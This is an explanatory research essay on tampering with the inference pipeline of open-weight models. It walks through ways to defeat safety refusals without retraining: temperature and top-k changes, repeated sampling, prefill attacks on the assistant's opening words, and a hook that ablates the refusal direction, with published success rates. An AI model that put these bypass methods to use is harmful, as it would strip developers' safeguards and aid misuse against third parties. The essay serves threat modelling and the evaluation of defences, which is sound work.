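# Pipeline and configuration tampering as a threat model for open-weight models

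## What runs when an open-weight model runs, and who can change it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. The weights are large files of numbers. Turning a question into an answer also takes a program that formats the conversation, code that does the arithmetic, configuration values, and a rule for picking each next word. These other parts make up the inference pipeline, and whoever runs the model controls all of it. Pipeline tampering means changing the inference pipeline so that the model behaves in ways its developer's safeguards should prevent, or in ways that harm its user. It does not require changing the prompt or the weights.

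"Pipeline and configuration tampering" is not a standard term. Researchers have published work on its parts under several names, and much of the safety work on open models concerns fine-tuning, further training that changes the weights. Tampering and fine-tuning raise the same background worry. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone can modify an open-weight model, nobody oversees its use, and no one can recall it once copies have spread. They cite estimates that the best open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models.

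### One request, start to finish

When someone types a question into a chat model running on a workstation, the first thing to run is the chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the single sequence the model takes as input. The model has no built-in slot for who is speaking, so the template inserts a marker that opens the user's turn, then the question, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Many templates also add a default system prompt, which contains standing instructions placed before anything the user types.

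The template often arrives in the same download as the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes open-weight releases as single files that bundle weights, tokenizer configuration and executable metadata. The template is the executable part, and it runs on every request. It is also easy to access. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of attacks on exposed model servers, reviews the commands of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. One command retrieves a model's template, and others create, copy and delete model files.

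Next a tokenizer cuts the sequence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Write r_l(t) for the vector of token t as it enters layer l. The layer computes an update u_l(t) from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds it:

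r_{l+1}(t) = r_l(t) + u_l(t)

This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a change to it at one layer also affects all later layers.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix. That gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

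Here τ is the temperature, one of the decoding settings. A high temperature flattens the probabilities and a low one sharpens them. At temperature zero, the software takes the most likely token. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach p. The software appends the chosen token and runs the model again, repeating until it picks an end marker.

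Decoding settings can change how likely a model is to refuse. As a simplified example, suppose only two tokens compete to open an answer, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to comply, and the refusal token's logit is higher by 4. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the compliant token's probability from about 2% to about 12%, without changing the weights or logits.

### Refusals and filters

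Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) describe the usual order of training in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*. Developers first pre-train the model on a very large body of text, which gives it its command of language and a great deal of knowledge, some of it dangerous. They then use supervised fine-tuning to train it on prompts paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to adjust it toward answers that people prefer. To produce refusals, developers include harmful requests in these later stages and train the model to decline them.

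A refusal comes out of the same arithmetic as any other answer, with no separate component that inspects requests and blocks them. Training has adjusted the weights so that the tokens that open a refusal get high probability after a harmful request in the usual format. Much of the dangerous knowledge can remain in the model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that attackers can target safety training to recover the capabilities it curbed. Developers also cannot train under every possible template, architecture setting and decoding rule, so refusals are not guaranteed to hold up outside the conditions of training, and whether they do has to be tested.

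A hosted model has more protection than one people run themselves. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) describes a hypothetical provider that can use rate limits, filters for harmful content, blocklists of addresses and devices, and checks on text before and after generation. People who run the model themselves can leave all of these out. Casper and colleagues think input and output filters are well worth releasing with open weights, presumably because well-meaning operators will keep them on, but call them trivial to disable. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) adds that rules about who gets access make no sense for weights that everyone already has.

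Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had over 3 million monthly downloads when they wrote. On a private machine, the refusals in the weights are therefore often the only safeguard left, and they depend on a pipeline that the developer does not control.

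### A notation

One expression covers the whole chain:

answer = D(F(θ, a, h; T(x)))

- x is the request, including any system prompt that the operator writes.
- T is the chat template together with the tokenizer. A default system prompt inside the template belongs here.
- F is the computation from tokens to logits.
- θ is the weights.
- a is the architecture settings, the values that fix how F uses the weights. One example is how many times a recurrent model loops through the same layers. Another comes from mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks: the number of sub-networks per token is a setting.
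- h is the activation hooks, code that reads or changes internal values such as the residual stream while the model runs. In ordinary use there are none, or they only read.
- D is the decoding rule. It acts once per token, so the expression is shorthand for a loop.

A prompt attack changes x, fine-tuning changes θ, and pipeline tampering changes T, a, h or D. A host's filters would be another function wrapped around the whole expression, and the operator of a downloaded model decides whether to use any.

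None of these changes requires special equipment. Jenny, Dentan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Activation Surgery* that engineers routinely use hooks to log hidden states, measure speed or build custom decoding, and that the same access lets an attacker overwrite a value before the next layer runs.

The boundaries between the symbols are not perfectly clear. Prefill, where the operator fixes the opening words of the answer and lets the model continue, could count under T or D. D seems the better fit, since the operator has overruled the decoding rule for the first few tokens. An operator can write some hooks permanently into the weights, which moves the same change from h to θ. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, alters θ without any training. The notation is useful for tracking what somebody changed, but not for deciding whether two changes differ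 in any way that matters.

### Four actors

The same change to the pipeline can have quite different victims depending on who makes it.

An operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the model on hardware it controls, may remove safeguards on purpose. Jenny and colleagues assume such an operator, with full access to the weights, the runtime and the internal values, but little training data and computing power. The operator gets what it wants, so the harm falls on third parties, such as the targets of a fraud. Hardly anyone else can notice, because the developer receives no logs and the weights on the operator's disk may match the official release bit for bit.

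Other operators weaken safeguards by accident while trying to save money. Using fewer loops, or fewer sub-networks per token, reduces computation, but an operator who checks only that the answers are still good could easily miss that the model has stopped refusing some requests. This puts the operator's own users at risk, along with anyone those users hurt with help the model would normally have refused. The operator could detect the change by running safety tests on the configuration it deploys. Vassilev and colleagues similarly recommend continuous monitoring of quantised models, partly because researchers have studied the effects of quantisation less thoroughly in generative models than in predictive ones.

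A supplier is anyone who distributes model files, including people who repackage another developer's model. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists three ways a bad file can reach its victim: a malicious maintainer, a compromised publishing account, and interception between a download mirror and the user. After editing the weights, the attacker in that paper has no further contact and cannot see the victim's queries or outputs. A supplier who edits the template works under the same limits and needs only the ability to distribute a modified file. The operator and its users suffer the harm. The operator could catch a changed template by comparing it with the developer's original or by reading it, since it is ordinary text. Relying on automated checks is riskier, because poisoned templates got past the security scans on the largest platform for open-weight models, according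 to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. Changes to weights are even harder to catch, because people may be unable to audit weights the way they audit open-source code, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

The remaining actor is the host, a company that runs the model for customers who see only its answers. A host or one of its employees can change any symbol in the expression, whether to cut costs or maliciously. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to deployed systems, includes an insider at the cloud provider or the developer who alters configuration files, parameters or the model itself. Customers bear the harm but have very little evidence of tampering, since sampling makes answers vary between runs even without it. One proposed remedy is verifiable inference, in which the host supplies evidence that it ran the agreed computation. *TensorCommitments* (2026) tests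 such a scheme against an adversary who tampers with weights, activations or prompts while keeping the last layer's values almost unchanged to make detection harder.

Intruders can probably be grouped with operators, because someone who gets into an exposed Ollama server gains much of the operator's power, including the commands for creating and deleting model files, though in this case the operator is also a victim.

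### How existing taxonomies divide the ground

Verma and colleagues come closest to defining pipeline tampering by what the attacker can do. They sort attacks by the access each one requires, and their "inference-time attacks" assume someone who has the weights, and therefore the activations, but lacks the compute to fine-tune. Such an attacker changes only the forward pass, the run from tokens to logits. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change. They put activation changes in this group, together with attacks on the tokenizer and on decoding. But tokenizing happens before the forward pass and decoding after it, so the definition doesn't cover everything in the group. The paper also classifies attacks inconsistently, elsewhere listing activation changes under "online training time" attacks and a decoding attack under side channels.

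*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) defines "model tampering" differently, as modifying weights or latent activations rather than searching for harmful inputs. This definition covers θ and h but not T, a or D. The paper's list of tampering attacks includes pruning, a standard way to make a model smaller by deleting weights. An evaluator's attack can therefore be the same step that an accidental operator takes to cut costs.

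The broadest existing category may be "model manipulation". *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of red teaming by Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024), defines it as directly changing parameters, activations or configurations. "Configurations" could include a and T, but the survey divides the category into decoding, activations and fine-tuning, and discusses neither templates nor architecture settings. Because the category includes fine-tuning, it can't be used to ask whether pipeline tampering differs from fine-tuning.

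The NIST taxonomy lists "source code control" as a capability for attacks on predictive AI, systems such as image classifiers, but not for attacks on generative AI. The term means modifying the code of the machine-learning algorithm, including third-party libraries, and the taxonomy's example is a backdoor planted when an organisation outsources its training. Together with "model control", which is control over parameters, it would seem to cover θ and most of the pipeline. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues list only four capabilities: control of training data, query access, control of outside resources such as web pages, and model control. Model control still means control over parameters, here through fine-tuning services or open weights. Temperature and logit bias (a user-set bonus or penalty on particular tokens) appear under query access, as settings a customer of a hosted model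 might adjust.

The taxonomy's list for generative AI has no entry for hooks, templates or architecture settings. The omission may be deliberate, since the taxonomy presents the list as a set of examples and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity. A poisoned template would fit its general discussion of supply chains. An operator who deliberately tampers with their own copy is harder to classify, because the taxonomy defines misuse as getting around restrictions imposed by the system's owner, and a person running a private copy is arguably the owner.

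| What changes | Verma and colleagues | Che and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues, generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, the request | Jailbreak, direct and infusion attacks | Input-space attack | Three prompt-based categories | Query access, resource control |
| θ, the weights | Training-time attack | Model tampering | Model manipulation | Model control |
| h, hooks | Inference-time attack | Model tampering | Model manipulation | None |
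| D, decoding | Inference-time or side-channel attack | None | Model manipulation | Query access |
| T, template and tokenizer | Tokenizer only | None | None | None |
| a, architecture settings | None | None | "Configurations", without examples | None |

Google's *SAIF Risk Map* lists "model source tampering" and "model deployment tampering" as separate risks. Google describes source tampering as interference with code, dependencies or weights by insiders or through the supply chain. This includes backdoors in the architecture definition, which can survive full retraining. Of these schemes, Google's is the clearest that a hostile change can lie outside θ. However, it addresses model creators protecting their own products, and does not cover an operator who attacks a model it has downloaded.

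### A separate class, or a cheaper route?

The gaps in the table would not matter much if pipeline tampering were only a cheaper way to get what fine-tuning already delivers. There is a good case that this is true for operators who tamper deliberately. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Verma and colleagues separate inference-time from training-time attackers largely by budget. On this view, an operator who uses hooks or decoding settings instead of fine-tuning saves some time and money without making the world more dangerous.

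The trouble with this argument is that the whole point of tamper resistance is to make misuse harder. The term refers to how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the model or its pipeline. Since no defence can rule out harmful fine-tuning, Casper and colleagues conclude that practical techniques can at best make it sufficiently onerous. If a developer makes fine-tuning harder but a user can get the same help by changing h or D with almost no effort, misuse is no harder than before. Keeping a dangerous subject out of what a model learns might also protect against pipeline tampering, even if nobody designed it to, because the model then has little for a new decoding rule to bring out.

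The comparison with fine-tuning is also much weaker for the other three actors. An operator cutting costs isn't looking for a way around refusals. If a supplier or host changes only the template, the weights can still pass every comparison with the original. So the answer may well differ by symbol and actor. It depends on whether an edit to θ would have had the same effect with similar effort, whether defences against fine-tuning also stop the change, and whether someone who inspects only the weights would miss it.

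## Sampling settings and forced opening words

Changing D, the decoding rule, is probably the easiest form of pipeline tampering. Temperature, top-k and top-p are single numbers that an operator can edit between questions. Forcing the answer to open with chosen words takes slightly more work, but it still requires no training or access to the model's internal values.

### What each setting does to a rare opening

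Suppose a model has just read a harmful request and can open its answer with only five tokens. Three begin a refusal, one ("Sure") begins a compliant answer, and one is a stray fragment that leads to nonsense. This example is invented, and a real vocabulary is much larger.

| Opening token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 4 | Top-p, p = 0.95 | Temperature 2, then top-p 0.95 |
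|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (refusal) | 90% | 99.5% | 62.3% | 90.5% | 93.75% | 65.3% |
| "Sorry" (refusal) | 6% | 0.4% | 16.1% | 6.0% | 6.25% | 16.9% |
| "Unfortunately" (refusal) | 2.5% | 0.1% | 10.4% | 2.5% | 0 | 10.9% |
| "Sure" (compliance) | 1% | 0.01% | 6.6% | 1.0% | 0 | 6.9% |
| Stray fragment | 0.5% | under 0.01% | 4.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature changes how likely "Sure" is but never rules it out. Top-k and top-p do rule tokens out, and they redistribute the removed probability among the tokens that remain. "Sure" is the fourth most likely token, so k = 4 keeps it and k = 3 removes it. Setting p = 0.95 also removes it, because "I" and "Sorry" add up to 96%. Top-p keeps few tokens when most of the probability is on a few, while top-k always keeps the same number.

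The settings also interact. In the last column, the higher temperature flattens the probabilities before top-p is applied, so it takes four tokens to reach 95%, and "Sure" ends up at almost 7%. An operator who checked a top-p value at one temperature would learn little about its effect at another.

### How often refusals change with temperature and chance

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt under 20 configurations, which combined four temperatures from 0 to 1.0 with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). Top-k and top-p were off. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

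For each prompt Larsen computed a stability index:

S = max_c(n_c) / N

Here n_c is the number of answers with label c, and N is 20. If all 20 answers get the same label, S is 1. One request for copyrighted text received 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so S = 11/20 = 0.55. Larsen counts a prompt as unstable when S is below 0.8.

Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts changed label at least once. One odd answer in 20 is enough to count as a change, and only 7% to 12% of prompts were unstable by the 0.8 rule. Some changes were between refusal and partial help, and counting partial help as refusal cuts the average share of changing prompts from 24.9% to 11.4%. The grader also caused some changes. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 154 prompts each produced five identical answers at temperature zero, and the grader still gave mixed labels to 9 of them.

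In Larsen's more detailed analysis, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, but none of the self-harm requests were. The headline range is therefore weak evidence about the requests that people worry about most. It does show that a single test answer can mislead, and that this risk grows with temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at 1.0.

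Full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature 1.0, which doesn't fit the view of high temperature as an attack. Larsen suggests that higher temperatures may produce less coherent answers that don't help with the request. The made-up table shows how this could happen. Going from temperature 1 to 2 multiplies the chance of "Sure" by about 6.6 and the chance of the stray fragment by about 9, and the same flattening applies at every later token. But Larsen didn't test this explanation, and 1.0 is not an extreme setting, since it leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Another possible explanation is that a higher temperature makes refusal more common where compliance is already the most likely answer, as it may be for some copyright requests.

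Average compliance is the wrong measure of the risk from a deliberate attacker, who can discard refusals and nonsense and needs only one good answer.

### Searching for a harmful answer

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, replaced random sampling with a search. Their "jailbreak oracle problem" takes a model, a prompt, a decoding rule and a grader, and asks whether any harmful answer r exists that is likely enough:

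Pr(r) ≥ ε · L_n

L_n is the average probability of the first n tokens of a typical answer, where n is the length of r. The threshold has to depend on length because each extra token makes an answer less probable. The researchers mostly set ε to 0.0001, so a harmful answer could be 10,000 times less likely than a typical one and still count.

Their program, BOA, first draws ten ordinary samples. If none is harmful, it searches the tree of possible continuations, using a grader's scores on partial answers to decide which branch to extend next. When it looks ahead from an early branch, it picks among the permitted tokens at random instead of by probability, because the most likely openings are usually refusals. BOA has ten minutes for each of the 128 prompts.

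For Llama 3.1 8B under its default settings, which use top-p, BOA found a harmful answer for 24% of prompts. Under top-k, it found one for more than 90%, whether k was 5, 10 or 20. The researchers attribute this to top-k keeping k tokens no matter how unlikely the last ones are, while top-p may leave only refusals to choose from when a model is confident in refusing.

The 90% figure is the share of prompts for which at least one sufficiently likely harmful answer exists. An operator who switched to top-k and asked once would usually still get a refusal. In the table, "Sure" has a probability of about 1% both with k = 4 and with no cut. Top-k looks dangerous here because top-p removes so much, but top-k can't offer a token that unrestricted sampling would not. The researchers also interpret ε = 0.0001 to mean that a harmful answer may appear once in 10,000 generations. This seems too simple,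 because the test compares one exact answer with a typical answer of equal length, and the combined chance of all harmful answers could be much higher or lower.

A BOA search that finds nothing is much less informative, because between 41% and 70% of searches ran out of time, depending on the model. Lin, Suri and colleagues describe BOA as a tool for falsifying safety claims, not for verifying them. Still, plain sampling with the same token budget found harmful answers for only 11.7% of prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, about half of BOA's figure.

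For 30 of the 128 prompts, the search failed under Llama's default settings but succeeded under the alternatives. The researchers suspect that safety training overfits to the default decoding rule. A more mundane explanation is that the default excludes more of the unlikely openings than most alternatives do. Either way, a safety result obtained with one decoding rule can fail under another. But for a model with latent adversarial training, a defence that trains against disturbances to internal values, the discovery rate rose only from zero by default to 2.3% with k = 5.

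### Asking again

An attacker can also leave every setting alone and repeat the question. If each try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, then

P(at least one success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

At p = 1%, the chance that at least one of 50 tries succeeds is about 39%, since 0.99^50 is about 0.61. The chance rises to about 60% with 90 tries and 95% with 300. At p = 0.01%, the chance of "Sure" at temperature 0.5, 50 tries give only a 0.5% chance of at least one success. On a private machine, no rate limit prevents someone from trying thousands of times.

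Independence is a fair assumption for repeated tries of one request under fixed settings, with fresh random numbers each time. The assumption fails if the software reuses the same seed or runs at temperature zero, because 50 tries are then little more than one. It also fails if the attacker rewords the request after reading each refusal, because rewording changes p.

The more common mistake is to put a benchmark average into the formula. Suppose a model always helps with one request in 100 and never with the rest. Its average compliance rate is 1%, and fifty tries per request still succeed on only 1% of requests, but the formula predicts 39%. The formula gives too high a figure whenever requests differ in their probability of a harmful answer, and in practice they differ widely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000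 answers to each of 313 harmful requests at temperature 1.0. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer was 74%, up from 1.6% when the model answered once at temperature zero. For Olmo-3-7B, it rose from 0.3% to 17.9%, so more than four-fifths produced nothing harmful in 10,000 tries. Harmless rewording could shift a request's probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

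Researchers disagree about how many samples a safety test needs. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) concludes that a moderate number often reveals most of the harmful behaviour that is practically observable. But Angell and colleagues found that the ranking of two models reversed after about 1,000 samples per request. A tester could reasonably stop early on a hosted product with rate limits, but the larger number looks more relevant for weights that anyone can run in bulk.

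Grading errors add up over repeated samples, as successes do. If a grader wrongly counts 1% of useless answers as successes, it has about a 39% chance of reporting at least one success in 50 independent answers from a model that never helped. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times without changing the wording. The attack success rate was 100% with a keyword check, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 50% with a model grader that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were.

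That experiment used a temperature of 0.8, the documented default of Ollama. Lin, Suri and colleagues list 0.6 as the default for the same model. So an operator can change the temperature just by choosing a popular program, without anyone deciding to weaken a safeguard.

### Why the first words carry so much of the refusal

All of these methods rely on reaching an unlikely opening by chance or search. Prefill removes the need. Ordinarily the model draws its first token from P(· | x), the probabilities given the request x. In a prefill attack the operator fixes the first k tokens, ŷ_1 to ŷ_k, and the model starts from there:

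y_{k+1} ~ P(· | x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k)

In the made-up table, this amounts to setting "Sure" to 100%. The model then continues a text in which it already appears to have agreed.

The usual explanation for why this works comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call the problem "shallow safety alignment": safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer. Write a harmful answer h as its first token h_1 and the remainder h_{>1}. Its probability is

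π(h | x) = π(h_1 | x) · π(h_{>1} | x, h_1)

Training can make the whole product zero by making the first factor zero, even if the second stays at 1. A prefill then supplies h_1, which removes the first factor and leaves only the second.

Two experiments support this account. In one, the researchers took models without safety training and made their answers begin with a refusal phrase. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests without a phrase and 2.1% with the most effective one, and Gemma-7B fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Written text that begins with a refusal commonly continues it, so safety training can get most of its visible effect by teaching only the opening. In the other experiment, they compared the probabilities that models with and without safety training assigned to each token of harmful answers. The probabilities differed most at the first few tokens and much less later.

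Qi and colleagues attribute this to how developers train models. People who write example answers don't naturally start giving harmful instructions and then refuse halfway. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings whose continuations would be penalised. This would also explain why sampling attacks work, since a random draw that avoids the refusal leads to a continuation that training rarely covered.

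Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output for 42% of requests when its response was forced to begin with the first five tokens of a real harmful answer, and for 57% with the first 40 tokens. The test somewhat favors the attacker, who already has the beginning of a harmful answer.

Partway through a harmful answer, the model may still detect that the content is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that inserting the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of such an answer restores a clear internal safety signal. This suggests that the model may continue more because its training has not connected the signal to stopping midway than because it fails to detect the harm.

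### Prefill across 50 models

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine of FAR.AI, 2026) is the largest test of prefill attacks so far. The researchers wrote 23 prefill strategies, with five variants of each for every request, and applied them to 50 models from six providers. The main test used 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two models graded the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if both judged the same answer to be real help.

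In the success rate for the best single strategy, a request counts as a success if any of that strategy's five variants works. In the combined rate for all strategies, it counts if any of the 115 attempts works. Making the same request 115 times without a prefill gives a fair comparison for the combined rate.

| Model | No prefill, 115 tries | Best single strategy, 5 tries | All strategies, 115 tries |
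|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 74% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 9% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | under 1% | 32% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prefill in its reasoning | under 1% | 17% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | 30% | 91% | 100% |

Prefill adds little to plain repetition for DeepSeek-R1, but it changes the results almost completely for Kimi-K2-Thinking. A developer who tested Kimi-K2-Thinking only by asking repeatedly would have thought it fairly safe. The "best single strategy" column slightly overstates how well an attacker would do, because the researchers chose the best strategy for each model after seeing the results.

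Larger models were not safer. The Llama 3 instruction-tuned models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, all had attack success rates of 97% or 98% with every strategy combined. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, the rate rose from 70% at 4 billion parameters to 84% at 235 billion. The choice of opening words mattered much more than model size. Averaged over six large models, a generic agreement to help worked on 20% of requests, one that named the topic worked on 47%, and the best strategy worked on 74%. Testing a model with only a generic opening would therefore greatly understate its vulnerability.

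Two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before the final answer, resisted prefill better. GPT-OSS-120B mostly rejected requests when the prefill was inside its reasoning, but this protection depended on the reasoning stage. When the researchers skipped that stage, requests succeeded 30% of the time over 115 tries even without a prefill, and 100% of the time with one. A prefill tailored to the model's style of reasoning succeeded 92% of the time with the reasoning stage left in place. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, tailoring the prefill raised the best success rate from 32% to 55%, and cutting the reasoning short raised it to 84%.

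The partial robustness of Qwen3-Next Thinking also depends on the graders. The best strategy succeeded on 88% of requests according to one grader and 97% according to the other, but on 32% when both had to count the same answer as a success. Successful attacks on Qwen models typically put the harmful material in the reasoning and often ended in a refusal, and the graders may have treated these mixed answers differently. Struppek and colleagues count them as successes, which seems right for an operator who can read the reasoning.

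Prefill had roughly the same success rate as editing the models' weights to remove refusals. A third model compared the answers for clarity and depth. It preferred the prefilled answers in 87% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, but preferred the edited models' answers in 86% and 92% of cases for the two Qwen3-Next models. Skipping the reasoning also lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on a mathematics test by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the strategy, though the tailored prefill lowered it by only about 5. The harmful requests were general questions that needed little reasoning, and the researchers did not check whether the answers were factually correct. Prefill might be less useful for harder technical work.

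### Training against prefill

If refusals fail because training never covered harmful openings, training on such openings should help. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins and then switches to a refusal. During training, the refusal came immediately half the time and after 1 to 100 harmful tokens the other half. Further training with these examples cut the success rate of prefill attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 42–57% to 3–5%. The success rate of an attack that varies temperature, top-k and top-p also fell, from 55% to 11% on one set of requests and from 84% to 1% on another. The model's general usefulness dropped only slightly.

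These large gains from a small dataset suggest that the weakness isn't inherent to language models. It is less clear how well the gains carry over to other openings, because the prefill test used the beginnings of ordinary harmful answers, and Struppek and colleagues found big differences between kinds of opening. *INSEP* (2026) addresses this more directly by training on 86 varied openings and testing on different ones.

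Other methods may improve resistance to prefill as a side effect. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its training, designed for attacks through the prompt, cut the average success rate of prefill attacks across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. However, the rate for Llama3-8B stayed at 83.5% or higher, a near-total failure that the average hides. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model in stages and measures how strongly it suppresses harmful tokens at each position compared with an unaligned model. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0 in units of log-probability, and robustness to prefill also improved.

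*ShallowDefend* (2026) moves the decision out of the opening words by having the model write an assessment of the request and commit to a decision before it replies. This spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment. However, the paper also found that overwriting the decision can make the reply safer or less safe, and an operator who can fix the opening words can presumably write the assessment and the decision too. *Any-Depth Alignment* reinserts the assistant's opening tokens while the model is writing, but an operator running the model on a private machine can leave that step out of the pipeline.

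*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still calls deep alignment an open challenge. That seems fair, because more than a year and a half after Qi and colleagues published their recovery examples, FAR.AI reported that large current models failed almost completely.

### Prompt attack or pipeline tampering?

Researchers disagree on how to classify prefill attacks. Qi and colleagues list them among inference-stage vulnerabilities, alongside attacks that add an optimised string to the prompt. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* calls them jailbreaks, but gives them a different threat model from prompt-based jailbreaks because the attacker controls the start of the assistant's answer. Struppek and colleagues treat them as distinct from both prompt attacks and changes to the weights.

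Prefill can be called a prompt attack because the model receives the request and the start of the answer as one sequence of tokens. Fixing the first ten tokens of an answer gives F the same kind of input as adding ten tokens to the request. Some hosts also offer prefill as an ordinary feature. Anthropic offered it for Claude in 2024, and customers who used it were not tampering with the pipeline or its configuration.

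The chat template puts the forced opening words after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where training has taught the model to treat text as its own. Someone typing into a normal chat window can't write there, and a filter that reads only the user's message will miss the attack. A host can switch prefill off if it finds the feature too risky, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do that for copies other people run.

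It makes sense to classify prefill by who can write in the assistant's turn. Prefill by a host's customer is close to a prompt attack, using permissions the host chose to grant. If the operator writes the prefill, it is pipeline tampering through D, and any test of tamper resistance should include it, including tests of models built to withstand fine-tuning.

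## Removing the refusal direction with activation hooks

Prefill changes the text that the model continues. An activation hook changes the numbers that the model computes from that text.

### What hooks are for

A hook is a function that an operator attaches to part of a model, such as one layer. Each time that part produces an output, the software passes it to the function before continuing. The function can record the output or return a different one for the rest of the model to use.

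Interpretability researchers, who study how models arrive at their answers, depend on hooks because they can learn little about a model's calculation from its answer alone. Engineers use hooks to find the layer where a faulty model's values go wrong. Hooks are also useful to companies that serve models. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in for vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models that ordinarily gives little access to internal values. One mode only reads these values, for example to detect malicious instructions hidden in a document or to estimate whether an answer is made up. The other mode changes them so that companies can correct a model's behaviour without taking it out of service for retraining, which Ko and colleagues argue is sometimes necessary.

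*Undercurrent* (2026) uses hooks to monitor models while they serve live requests, and *VERS* (2026) uses one to steer a model's reasoning. The VERS hook stores only a vector and a schedule for applying it, and it leaves the weights unchanged. An attack on refusals can take the same form. Blocking hooks in a serving program to prevent tampering would also disable monitors that rely on them, and operators of open-source software could remove the block anyway.

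### The refusal direction

The best-known attack of this kind dates from 2024. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a consistent difference between how chat models process harmful and harmless requests. They ran each model on 128 instructions of each kind and averaged the residual-stream vectors for each group. Subtracting one average from the other gives the "difference-in-means" vector:

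d = average(h, harmful) − average(h, harmless)

Here h is the residual-stream vector of one token, not the set of hooks as in the earlier expression. Dividing d by its length gives r, a unit vector in the same direction. The researchers computed candidate directions at many points in the model and kept the one that worked best on separate prompts. They excluded the layers closest to the output because removing a direction there might only stop the model from writing "I", a token that often opens a refusal.

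The hook then removes r from the residual stream, at every layer and for every token:

h′ = h − r(r · h)

The dot product r · h measures how far h points along r. Multiplying it by r gives the part of h that lies along r, and subtracting that part from h leaves the rest unchanged.

In two dimensions, take r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). Their dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the part of h along r is (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it gives h′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r because their dot product is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The subtraction removes one of two dimensions here, but a real residual stream has thousands, so the model keeps nearly everything else it has computed.

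Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, and the hook removed most of these refusals. For Llama 3 8B, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier rated as safe fell from 97% to 15%.

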